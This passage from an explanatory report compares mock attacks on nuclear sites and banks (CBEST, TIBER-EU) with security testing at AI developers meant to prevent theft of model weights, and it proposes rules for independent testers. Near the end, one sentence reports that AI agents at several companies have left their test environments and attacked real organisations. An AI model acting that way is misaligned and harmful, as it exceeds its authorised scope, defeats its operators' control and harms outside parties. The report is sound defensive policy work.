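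| Weakness | At nuclear sites | At AI developers | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forewarned defenders | Guards know the date, and some have learned the plan | Most defenders need not know about a test | Only if the developer lets it |
| Testers paid by the tested | A guard company supplied the attackers | Developers hire the testers or use their own staff | Yes, in a milder form |
| Rules that exclude real tactics | Exercises leave out parts of the threat | Testers can't bribe, coerce or attack suppliers | Yes, and it is worse |
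| Few trials | One to three NRC-led exercises in three years | Small tests can run daily, but full red-team exercises are rare | Partly |
| Secret results | The public has seen yearly totals | The public sees almost nothing | Yes, and it is worse |
| Faults left uncorrected | Some stayed open for over a year | Software is quicker to repair, but outsiders can't check | Partly |
| Good test days, poor ordinary days | Guards slept between exercises | Staff may ignore alarms, but computers keep records | Yes, but it is easier to measure |
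| Unnoticed theft | Stolen uranium is missing from the store | Copied weights are still there | No, this problem is largely new |

### Surprise and frequency

Nuclear sites announce mock attacks because armed guards might otherwise fire real weapons. A simulated intrusion into a computer network carries no such danger, so a developer can tell a few trusted agents about it without telling the rest of its security team. Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report, recommends this in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He points out that if defenders know an attack is coming, it is no surprise when they catch it. Word of the test can still leak, as the written test at Y-12 did.

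Testers can also attack computer systems while people are using them, whereas no nuclear plant would let a mock attacker blow up a working pump. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes tests on a live university network. The AI agents were given a login and a list of roughly 8,000 addresses they could test, and were told not to touch any others.

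Clients don't always let testers attack the real system. According to *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), an interview study of professional testers, clients commonly provide a separate environment so that testers can try destructive attacks. Using a copy is sensible, but it may lack a mistake that somebody made in the real system.

Nuclear exercises provide too few trials, and AI developers can only partly solve this problem by running a small scripted attack every night. A script that fails will fail again the next night unless something has changed, so repeating it can reveal that a software update has reopened an old security hole, but it is a poor way to predict what a creative opponent would do. Testing that takes a skilled team weeks or months, and *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) describes such exercises as typically "one-shot". One result doesn't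 support statistical conclusions, and it depends heavily on the team's skill.

Developers also need more tests than plants do because their systems change faster. A plant's walls and pumps change little in three years. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024) states that a penetration test is valid only for the time at which it takes place, because people discover new vulnerabilities and change how systems are set up. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. A developer that tests and changes its systems every week gets 52 results a year, each about a slightly different system.

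### Records of ordinary days

Nobody at Peach Bottom could look up which guards had been awake on a given night. A developer's computers can record logins, approvals and file transfers, so a reviewer can check how the defences worked on days without a test. This is probably the most valuable advantage developers have over nuclear sites, but it only helps if somebody reads the records.

The US military's tests of its weapon systems show that operators can miss an attack even when the system detects it. The military has teams of testers hack these systems during development, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviews tests from 2012 to 2017. GAO found several cases in which the system's logs had recorded the testers' activity but the operators had not checked the logs. One team worked unnoticed for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy".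 On one system, software correctly flagged the intruders, but its warning light was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. When testers rebooted another system to simulate an attack, the operators assumed it was one of the usual unexplained crashes.

An announced test would have hidden some of these problems, because operators who expect an attack read their logs. A developer can find them by testing without warning and comparing what the testers did with what the defenders noticed.

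Logs can also be incomplete or false. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), which deals with automated tests, considers an adversary who edits, removes or reorders log entries afterwards, or rewrites the whole log. Logs are strong evidence only if neither an intruder nor the staff under test can alter every copy. They also cannot show what nobody recorded, as Anthropic learned from its filter failure.

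### Who pays the testers

Wackenhut guarded many of the plants that its own team attacked in exercises. A specialist security firm usually has no such stake in the defence, and clients may wonder what they are paying for if it never finds anything. But the developer still chooses the firm, agrees the scope and decides whether to hire it again. There are only a few leading AI developers, so a firm that specialises in testing them can't easily afford to lose one as a client.

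Firms that sell their clients other services have a stronger reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues cite Arthur Andersen, which received $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. They also describe the risks of having a company's own staff do the checking, as at Boeing, where some employees certified aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In internal surveys, 39 percent of these employees reported "undue pressure" from management and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. AI developers that rely on in-house testers could face the same problem.

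Even testers who want to succeed may not try to avoid detection. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that some organisations admit their testers always get in, but take comfort in always detecting them. If clients judge a team only on whether it gets in, it has little reason to hide. Its attack is then a fair test of whether the defences keep intruders out, but it doesn't show whether the defenders would notice an intruder who tried to stay hidden.

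### What lawful testers cannot do

Mock attackers at a nuclear plant can imitate much of what a small armed team would do, using blanks instead of bullets. But testers cannot imitate some of the best ways to steal an AI model's weights without doing harm. RAND's 2024 report identified 38 methods of attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. A summary of the report by the law firm Hogan Lovells lists bribery, extortion, insiders, and attacks through suppliers' equipment, code or access.

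With the developer's permission, a tester could offer an employee a sham bribe, but the result would be hard to interpret. The employee might refuse because the offer looked suspicious, while a state could spend years choosing the right person and offer far more money. If the employee accepted, the test would ruin the career of someone who might otherwise never have been tempted. There is no acceptable way to simulate a threat against an employee's family. Nevo wants testers to have as much freedom as possible, but he accepts that some methods would be immoral.

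A developer can authorise an attack on its own systems, but it needs a supplier's consent to attack the supplier's. One weapon system that GAO examined relied on a contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. In several other tests, the testers had only limited or simulated connections to outside systems. None of the tests GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts. Such limits matter for AI developers too, because a test confined to Anthropic's own network would probably have missed both the flaw in its contractors' data-collection platform and the error in Irregular's test environment.

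Testers also have less time and fewer people than a state. Most of the weapons tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Officials told GAO that a determined attacker could spend months or years on a target. According to *AI Integrity*, the most capable states can assign 1,000 people to a top-priority operation for several years, with a budget of nearly $1 billion. A client can't make up the difference by adding testers halfway through, because newcomers lack the team's knowledge of the target, according to the professionals in *Understanding Hackers' Work*.

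Government testers have some of the same difficulties. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of military systems. *Cyber Assessments*, part of the office's report for fiscal year 2019, described a "widening gap" between the military's own red teams and state attackers, and warned that unrepresentative tests could create false confidence. The assessment is seven years old, but it suggests that even a government can't easily build a red team that matches its rivals.

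### What a clean report proves when the scope is narrow

Suppose five independent routes lead to a developer's weights. The rules allow testers to attack software that faces the internet, use stolen passwords and enter the office, but not to bribe an employee or compromise a supplier. Using invented numbers, suppose a real attacker has a 5 percent chance of succeeding by each of the three permitted routes and a 30 percent chance by each of the two excluded ones.

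| Routes | Calculation | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Three tested | 1 − 0.95³ | 14% |
| Two excluded | 1 − 0.70² | 51% |
| All five | 1 − (0.95³ × 0.70²) | 58% |

The testers try their three routes, fail, and write a clean report. No test can prove that those routes are completely closed. Even if this one did, an attacker who could also bribe staff and compromise suppliers would still have a 51 percent chance of success, so the total risk would fall by only seven percentage points.

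The actual report proves less than that. If the testers are as good as the real attackers, and good defences give them a 5 percent chance of success on each tested route, they will fail on all three routes 86 percent of the time. If poor defences give them a 30 percent chance on each, they will still fail on all three 34 percent of the time. A clean report is about two and a half times as likely with good defences as with poor ones. Someone who had thought good and poor defences equally likely should now be 71 percent confident that the defences on those three routes are good, and should not change their mind about bribery or suppliers.

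If the testers are weaker than the real attackers, the report proves even less. Brundage and colleagues argue that when testers imitate a state attack, an easy break-in shows that the defences probably wouldn't stop a real attacker of similar skill, but a failed attempt does not show that a real state attack would fail.

The 58 percent figure assumes that the attacker tries all five routes and that success on one has no effect on the others. If the same conditions made several routes succeed or fail together, the total would be lower, though never below 30 percent, the chance that bribery alone succeeds. The total could also be higher than 58 percent, because a bribed employee might hand over passwords or open a door.

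Testers can examine part of an excluded route by starting partway along it. Suppose the 30 percent chance that bribery succeeds is the product of a 60 percent chance that an employee accepts and a 50 percent chance that this employee can then get the weights out. Testers who start with an employee's account can measure the second chance. If repairs cut it to 10 percent, the chance that bribery succeeds falls to 6 percent, even though nobody has tested how likely an employee is to accept.

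Organisations may dismiss the results of such tests. Some officials in charge of weapon systems told GAO that the tests were unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an attacker would. Test organisations and officials from the National Security Agency replied that this help made up for the limits on testers' time and money. The testers have the better argument if a real attacker could plausibly obtain the same help. If not, a developer could give its testers that help and then cite it to dismiss every break-in.

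### Thefts that leave nothing missing

A careful count can reveal missing uranium but not copied model weights, because copying leaves the originals in place. A developer can therefore have its weights stolen and still believe its defences work. Long intrusions do happen. According to GAO, the hackers who stole personnel files on 4.2 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management were in its networks for at least 14 months.

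A record of no known thefts is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that someone has stolen a developer's weights, and that the developer would notice 30 percent of such thefts. If it has noticed none, your estimate should fall only to 15 percent. If it would notice 95 percent of thefts, as a store with reliable inventories might, your estimate should fall to about 1 percent.

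The same uncertainty affects estimates of insider theft. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies that took security most seriously. He argued that no chief executive could find 50 employees and be at least 98 percent confident that each would not steal the weights. If each of 50 employees had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. For 300 employees, it would be over 99 percent. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft. The 2 percent figure may be too high, since doubting someone's honesty is not the same as expecting them to steal, or thefts may have happened that nobody has noticed or announced.

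Copying weights can be hard to hide because the files are large. Nevo suggests letting researchers run their own code on the weights but limiting the output to, for example, 100 bits per second. At that rate, copying one terabyte would take about 2,500 years. The limit only works if a thief can't get around it, which testers can check. They can also measure how often defenders notice copying, because the testers know exactly what they took and when.

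### Repairs that outsiders cannot see

Finding a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. GAO found that before one of the weapons tests, the organisation had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the new test team used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Officials said they had identified a solution but hadn't put it in place because of a contractor's error. At Los Alamos, faults found in a mock attack stayed unresolved for more than a year.

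AI developers have fewer excuses for delaying repairs. They can often fix software without any physical construction, and a bad update to an office system does less harm than one to an aircraft. Some faults will still take longer to fix, especially if the fix means removing access that researchers use every day.

Outsiders have little way of knowing which faults remain. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) notes that commercial penetration tests produce confidential reports. The NRC has at least published yearly totals of wins and losses and given Congress a classified account. Anthropic and OpenAI publish no comparable totals, so outsiders have to judge them largely by the controls they describe. Weapon system officials also cited lists of controls when they told GAO that their systems were secure, including some that nobody had tested. Testers routinely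 defeated controls that were on such lists but worked badly in practice.

### Whether the comparison misleads

One could object that lessons from mock attacks on nuclear sites may be of little use to AI developers, because nuclear guards face a defined attacker at a fixed site. An AI developer has to worry about anyone with an internet connection, and its secrets are spread across data centres, offices, suppliers and employees' memories.

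AI developers can define the attacker, at least on paper. *AI Integrity* describes a criminal group as about ten experienced people with up to $1 million, and a standard operation by a capable intelligence agency as about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million. A developer can choose one of these opponents and test against it. But Anthropic itself chose which attackers to plan for, whereas the NRC chooses for nuclear plants. A plant can also test its defenses against a full-sized mock attack team, but no developer can do that if its chosen opponent has 1,000 people.

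The comparison with a guarded building works reasonably well for a developer's model weights but badly for the research behind them, which is a less fixed target. Weights are files, so a developer can list where they are and who can reach them. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), the techniques that improve AI systems are found in code, documents, messages and people's expertise, and some can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen.

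The objection is therefore partly right, but it gives developers no reason to trust their tests more. If their attackers are harder to imitate and their secrets harder to locate, a penetration test that finds no problems proves less than a mock attack that the guards at a nuclear plant defeat. The objection also does not apply to the human weaknesses. People can leak a test plan, avoid upsetting a client or put off a repair whether they are protecting a reactor or a computer network.

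The weapons tests support this, because they involved attacks on computer systems and still had narrow scopes, ignored alarms and unrepaired faults. The tests date from 2012 to 2017, and leading AI developers are probably better at securing software than the military was then. They may fail much less often, but they can still fail in the same ways.

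## Which rules could make tests of AI developers trustworthy?

Regulators in Britain and the European Union already arrange secret mock attacks on the live systems of large banks. Their rules would have made several of the nuclear failures less likely, including guards being warned in advance and faults going unfixed for a year. But the bank hires the testers, the tests are rare, and outsiders do not learn how a particular bank did. AI developers could follow most of these rules, but an outside authority should choose the testers and the attacks.

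### Three sets of rules

Britain's scheme, CBEST, dates from 2014, according to the Bank of England's guide for participating firms, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The Bank runs the scheme with the Financial Conduct Authority, another financial regulator. They ask selected banks, insurers and market operators to be tested, sometimes after a security incident. Firms can also volunteer.

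The European Central Bank (ECB) has a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which countries can adopt voluntarily. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected institutions to undergo threat-led penetration tests at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*. The ECB announced in *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) that it had revised TIBER-EU to match the Act.

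The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules. They apply to the most important banks, payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, and the leading trading venues, among others. If an authority decides that a test isn't justified, it can exempt the institution.

### One test from start to finish

An EU test begins with a letter from the authority. The bank then has three months to send a project plan and a code name, and six months to propose a scope, which lists the critical functions that the testers will attack. Both the bank's board and the authority have to approve the scope. In CBEST, the regulators name the important services themselves. The bank proposes which computer systems to attack and explains its choice, and the two sides agree on what the testers will try to do, such as reading secret data or stopping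 a payment service. At an AI developer, the scope might include the storage that holds the model weights, and the testers' goal might be to copy a marker file from it.

Only a small control team of the bank's trusted agents knows about the test. CBEST calls for senior people from the top of the chain that handles security incidents, since they can keep a mock attack from setting off a real emergency. It usually allows one expert for each system under test, and the regulators must approve every name the bank adds or removes. Keeping the team small reduces the risk of a leak. If each person had an independent 1 percent chance of revealing the test, the chance of a leak would be about 10 percent with 10 people and 40 percent with 50.

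An outside intelligence company then studies the bank as an attacker would. It looks for exposed servers, leaked data and useful details about staff, and works out which criminals or states might attack this bank and how. Under CBEST, the company should avoid direct contact with the bank's systems where possible, so that the security staff don't notice. If the company finds a major flaw, it must tell the control team immediately. The bank can repair the flaw, and the testers can later act as if it were still there.

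The intelligence company turns its findings into attack scenarios. Under the EU rules, the leader of the bank's control team selects at least three of them, after hearing from the testers and the authority. At most one may involve a threat beyond current intelligence. That option would be useful to AI developers because future attackers may use methods nobody has seen yet. The authority must approve the intelligence report and then the testers' plan of attack.

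The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. Every week the testers report to the control team and the authority. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the next line of defence. If an employee notices the intrusion, the control team has to contain the response and propose a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, the testers and the defenders may continue the exercise together.

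The defenders learn that the attack was a test only when it is over. The testers submit their report within four weeks. The defenders have ten weeks to write their own, and in that time the two sides replay the attack, comparing each move with what the defenders saw and did. In CBEST, the testers should also give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and resources. This is useful when a test finds no weaknesses, because that result might reflect a short test more than a good defence.

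The bank must then send the authority a summary and a repair plan. For each fault, the plan gives the cause, the remedy, the expected completion date, the staff responsible and the risk of doing nothing. Finally, the authority attests that the bank has met the test's requirements. This attestation does not mean the defences held, and a bank can lose it by failing to keep the test secret.

Neither of the financial-sector schemes, CBEST and TIBER-EU, has a pass mark, and the NRC is abandoning its own labels for test results for similar reasons. Financial regulators lose little without a pass mark, because the testers' report still records how far the testers got in each scenario. The NRC could keep such a record too, though the commissioners have not required one.

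### Who may test, and how often

In CBEST, the bank hires the testers but must choose a company that the Bank of England has accredited. The EU sets minimum qualifications instead. An outside team needs a leader with at least five years' experience, at least two more testers with two years each, and references from five earlier jobs. The bank must show the authority evidence of this before signing a contract, and may not sign if the authority finds that the testers don't qualify. If the team meets the minimum, the authority can't replace it with a better one.

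The European Commission also tries to separate attack from defence. The intelligence company's staff may not help defend the bank at the same time, or provide other services that could create a conflict of interest. Testers may not work for an intelligence company that is also defending the bank. These rules are legally binding, whereas the NRC could not enforce Wackenhut's commitments.

But the clause about testers, taken alone, would not apply to a company that tests and defends the same bank but sells no threat intelligence. The restrictions also cover only simultaneous work, so testers could still hope to win a contract to defend the bank the following year.

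An EU institution can use its own employees as testers if the authority approves. They must have worked for the institution or its group for at least a year, and the institution needs a policy on their conflicts of interest. Every third test must use outsiders, and a team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal. With one test every three years, such an institution could go nine years between external tests. That would be far too long for an AI developer, given that ChatGPT is less than four years old.

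The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) gives cost and effort as the reasons for the three-year norm. The nuclear exercises had the same interval, but a bank's defenders face many more hours of testing. A twelve-week attack covers about 8 percent of the three years, and the defenders don't know when it will happen. A long covert attack therefore measures readiness on ordinary nights much better than an announced exercise does. It is still one attack by one team, so it does not provide the dozens of independent results needed to estimate how often the defences would fail.

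Under CBEST, testers should also tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has left vulnerable systems out of the scope, warned its security staff about the test, manipulated the final report or pressed the testers for a good result. The bank must report testers who manipulate the process. The regulators can demand every draft of the testers' reports, which makes it risky to remove a finding.

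In 2004, the nuclear industry's head of security had no obligation to report a broken commitment. A written duty to report is better, but testers who report a client may lose that client, and perhaps others. They are more likely to report a blatant tip-off than a test scope that slightly favors the client.

### What the British tests have found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) combines the results of 13 tests. The regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. A tactic is a step in an attack, such as stealing a password or moving from one computer to another, so the count does not show how many firms the testers defeated.

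Many of the faults were basic. Some firms had unpatched systems and weak passwords, and staff kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders. Helpdesks did too little to verify callers' identities. Poorly adjusted monitoring missed the early stages of attacks, and some firms had not properly separated their development systems from those that served customers.

The testers most often imitated capable states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. But an attacker doesn't need a state's resources to exploit some weaknesses, such as passwords kept in a spreadsheet. AI developers can therefore learn a lot from testers much weaker than a leading intelligence agency, provided they don't treat a report that finds no weaknesses as evidence that such an agency would fail to break in.

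It is hard to tell whether CBEST has made firms more secure. The Bank of England says the programme improves resilience, but the Bank also runs it. The tests were still finding basic faults after 11 years, which could mean that firms learn slowly or that the regulators are testing different firms. The 2025 report was the first to analyse attackers' methods in this way, so it can't show a trend. It also doesn't give the number of tests in which the attackers reached their goal or the defenders noticed them. The NRC's old yearly totals were more informative about this.

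### Would these rules have prevented the nuclear failures?

| Nuclear failure | Rule in finance | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Guards knew the date or the plan | Only a small control team knows | A trusted agent can still reveal the test |
| Plants added guards for the exercise | Covert attack for at least 12 weeks (EU) | Staff may be more alert if they think a test is due |
| A guard company supplied the attackers | Limits on working for both sides (EU) | The bank selects and pays the testers |
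| Exercises left out parts of the threat | An outside company writes the scenarios | The bank's team leader chooses among them (EU) |
| Faults stayed open | Repair plan that supervisors follow up | Repairs can take a year or longer |
| Each site had few exercises | One long test every three years (EU) | There are still too few results for statistics |

The financial rules improve on the nuclear ones most in their secrecy. Even DOE's short-notice tests give guards some time to prepare, while a bank's defenders should have none. A bank would also struggle to copy the plants that brought in extra guards, because it would have to keep the extra staff on duty for months.

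The rules would have been less certain to prevent the leak at Y-12 in 2012, which began when a trusted agent forwarded the test. CBEST forbids the control team to share the final intelligence reports with colleagues until the whole process is over, so the same act would clearly break the rules, but someone could still do it. The Bank of England's 2025 report mentions no leaks, though there may have been some that nobody discovered.

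Choosing the scenarios is a more serious problem. A bank has as much reason to avoid hard attacks as the NRC had in the 1990s, and under the EU rules its own employee picks the scenarios. The authority can reject a poor selection, but it reviews a list the bank has already narrowed.

Repairs are also slow by an AI developer's standards. Suppose EU testers find a fault in the first week of a 12-week attack. The defenders have up to ten weeks after the attack to write their report, and the repair plan is due eight weeks after the authority confirms that both reports are complete. Even if the authority confirms this on the day it gets them, the plan could be due as late as 30 weeks after the attack began. A bank can repair a fault sooner, but a sudden repair might alert the defenders. An AI developer needs fixed deadlines, such as the two weeks that Gekker and colleagues suggest for urgent faults.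 It also needs CBEST's method for letting testers continue as if a repaired flaw were still there.

AI developers could also learn from how finance tests for attacks through suppliers. CBEST requires the bank and the intelligence company to discuss attacks through insiders and suppliers in every test. The bank can include a supplier's staff in the control team, and the testers can start with a real employee's account and device. The EU also allows several institutions that share a technology supplier to hold a pooled test, in which at least one scenario must include the supplier's systems. Two AI developers that share a data centre or evaluation contractor could do the same. A pooled test of Irregular's environment might have found the error that affected both Anthropic and OpenAI.

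However, CBEST may leave out physical attacks and some other scenarios for legal or ethical reasons. The EU regulation lists physical break-ins among the skills testers need. Rules for AI developers should follow the EU regulation, because a thief might enter an office or data centre to reach the weights.

### Assurance levels for AI developers

The rules for outside assessment of AI developers are much less mature. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that standards for how companies should work with assessors were only beginning to emerge. They propose regular audits in which independent experts get access to confidential information and check a developer's claims. The audits would cover the misuse of AI systems, unintended behaviour, social harms such as addiction, and information security, including the theft of models.

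Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | How the auditors work | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system | Starting point for frontier AI in general |
| 2 | They see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
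| 3 | They take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | They can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels rate the audit and are separate from RAND's five security levels, which rate a developer's defences. A careful Level 2 audit might establish that a developer could stop only opportunistic criminals.

Audits and covert attacks also reveal different problems. Auditors who interview staff and read internal records can discover that managers keep postponing a repair, which testers might never learn, while testers can discover that a control that looks good in those records doesn't work. A rule that requires only an audit could therefore leave a developer's defences untested, even if the auditors are honest and have excellent access. The rule should explicitly require a live attack, and the auditors should check how that attack was set up.

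Brundage and colleagues also propose that every finding list the conditions under which it is valid, and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. This would suit live tests. A clean result from a test of a developer's weight storage, for example, might lapse when the developer moves the weights to another data centre or gives a new contractor access. The EU's three-year cycle does not work this way, and AI developers should be slower to copy that cycle than any other feature of the EU's scheme.

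Some of the paper's 48 listed authors work for organisations that could gain from more auditing, such as METR and UL Solutions, which tests products. They make a good case that companies should not check their own work. Their call to increase the number of auditors quickly deserves a little more scrutiny, and they themselves warn that rapid growth could lower quality.

### Who should choose and pay the testers

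Weak security can look strong in a test if the testers lack skill, the scenario is easy, the defenders know the test is coming or the report plays down the findings. Whoever hires the testers can influence all four.

| Design | Who selects the testers | Who pays | Who sets the attack | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penetration test | The developer | The developer | The developer and the testers | The testers, who report to the developer |
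| CBEST | The firm, from an accredited list | The firm | An outside intelligence company and the testers, with comments from regulators | The testers and the regulators |
| EU rules | The bank, unless the authority objects | The bank | An outside company, the bank and the authority | The testers, the defenders and the authority |
| DOE inspections | DOE's oversight office | The government | DOE's inspectors, from a catalogue | DOE's inspectors |
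| Levy on developers | An authority | All leading developers | An authority, using outside intelligence | The testers and the authority |

The last design is the strongest in theory. Each developer would pay a fee to an authority, which would assign testers from an accredited pool. Testers would then gain nothing by pleasing a particular developer, and a developer could not replace a team for being too successful. The authority would also select the scenarios, but the developer could object to unsafe or impossible ones.

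A levy only moves the conflict of interest to the authority. An agency that wants to show its oversight works may prefer easy tests, as the NRC did. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It could withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. To be useful here, it would also need to check whether the authority had set a hard enough test.

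If a levy proves politically impossible, a developer could still pay testers directly under stricter terms. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard contracts that keep companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and wait before moving between the industry and auditing. A waiting period for testers would close the gap in the EU rules that lets a tester hope for a defence contract the following year. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testers between tests and questions those that don't. Changing testers brings in different methods, and testers who know a rival will come next have a reason not to overlook faults.

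The first of these changes should be to have someone other than the developer choose the scenario. This requires no new system of payment. Even testers who depend on a developer's money may do good work if someone else has given them a hard target and will see the result.

A European country might be able to start with an existing framework, TIBER-EU. The ECB designed it mainly for important financial institutions with mature technology, but says that organisations of any type or size can use it and that countries may extend it to other sectors. An AI developer could also volunteer to be tested. It would be difficult to find an authority whose staff understand both intelligence agencies and AI development. The EU wants its test managers to be able to challenge the testers' proposals, and DOE's experience in 2012 showed what can happen when officials lack the expertise to do so.

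### What strict tests would cost

The ECB warns that live tests can crash systems, interrupt services, and lose or expose data. At an AI developer, a mistake could stop a long training run or expose the model's weights. The control team can halt a bank's test at any time. EU testers must afterwards remove any malicious software they installed and securely delete the passwords they obtained. They must also provide "kill switches" tied to the test's scope and dates. These switches will matter more if AI agents carry out the tests, since agents at several companies have already left their test environments and attacked real organisations.

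Skilled testers are scarce. The smallest team the EU normally accepts is three people working for 12 weeks, or 36 person-weeks. *AI Integrity* expects a capable intelligence agency to assign 100 people to a standard operation, who would put in 5,200 person-weeks in a year, 144 times as much. A developer can hire a larger team for longer, but only if enough qualified people exist. In exceptional circumstances, the EU lets an institution use testers who don't meet EU standards, provided the institution reduces the resulting risks. If AI developers had the same option, they could easily end up using it routinely.

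A shortage of testers also makes it harder to rotate them. If only two or three companies can imitate a serious attack on a developer, each will soon return to the same client. Pooled tests would save some work. Governments could also lend experts, although their own agencies may need the same people.

The testers' report is also dangerous, because a thief could use it to get in. CBEST handles this by using code names and removing server names, internet addresses and other technical details before the report goes to the regulator. The EU's test managers can also ask for reports without sensitive information. These precautions are sensible, but an authority that sees only a redacted report can't fully check the testers' conclusions. It could send a few security-cleared experts to read the full report at the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for auditors,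 who would view the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements.

The complete audit report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. For a live test, the summary could leave out every technical detail and still be useful. It could give the dates, who selected the testers, which methods were off limits, whether the testers reached their goal, whether the defenders noticed, and how many serious faults were still open after their deadline. If the developer published it after making the urgent repairs, a thief would learn little about how to get in.
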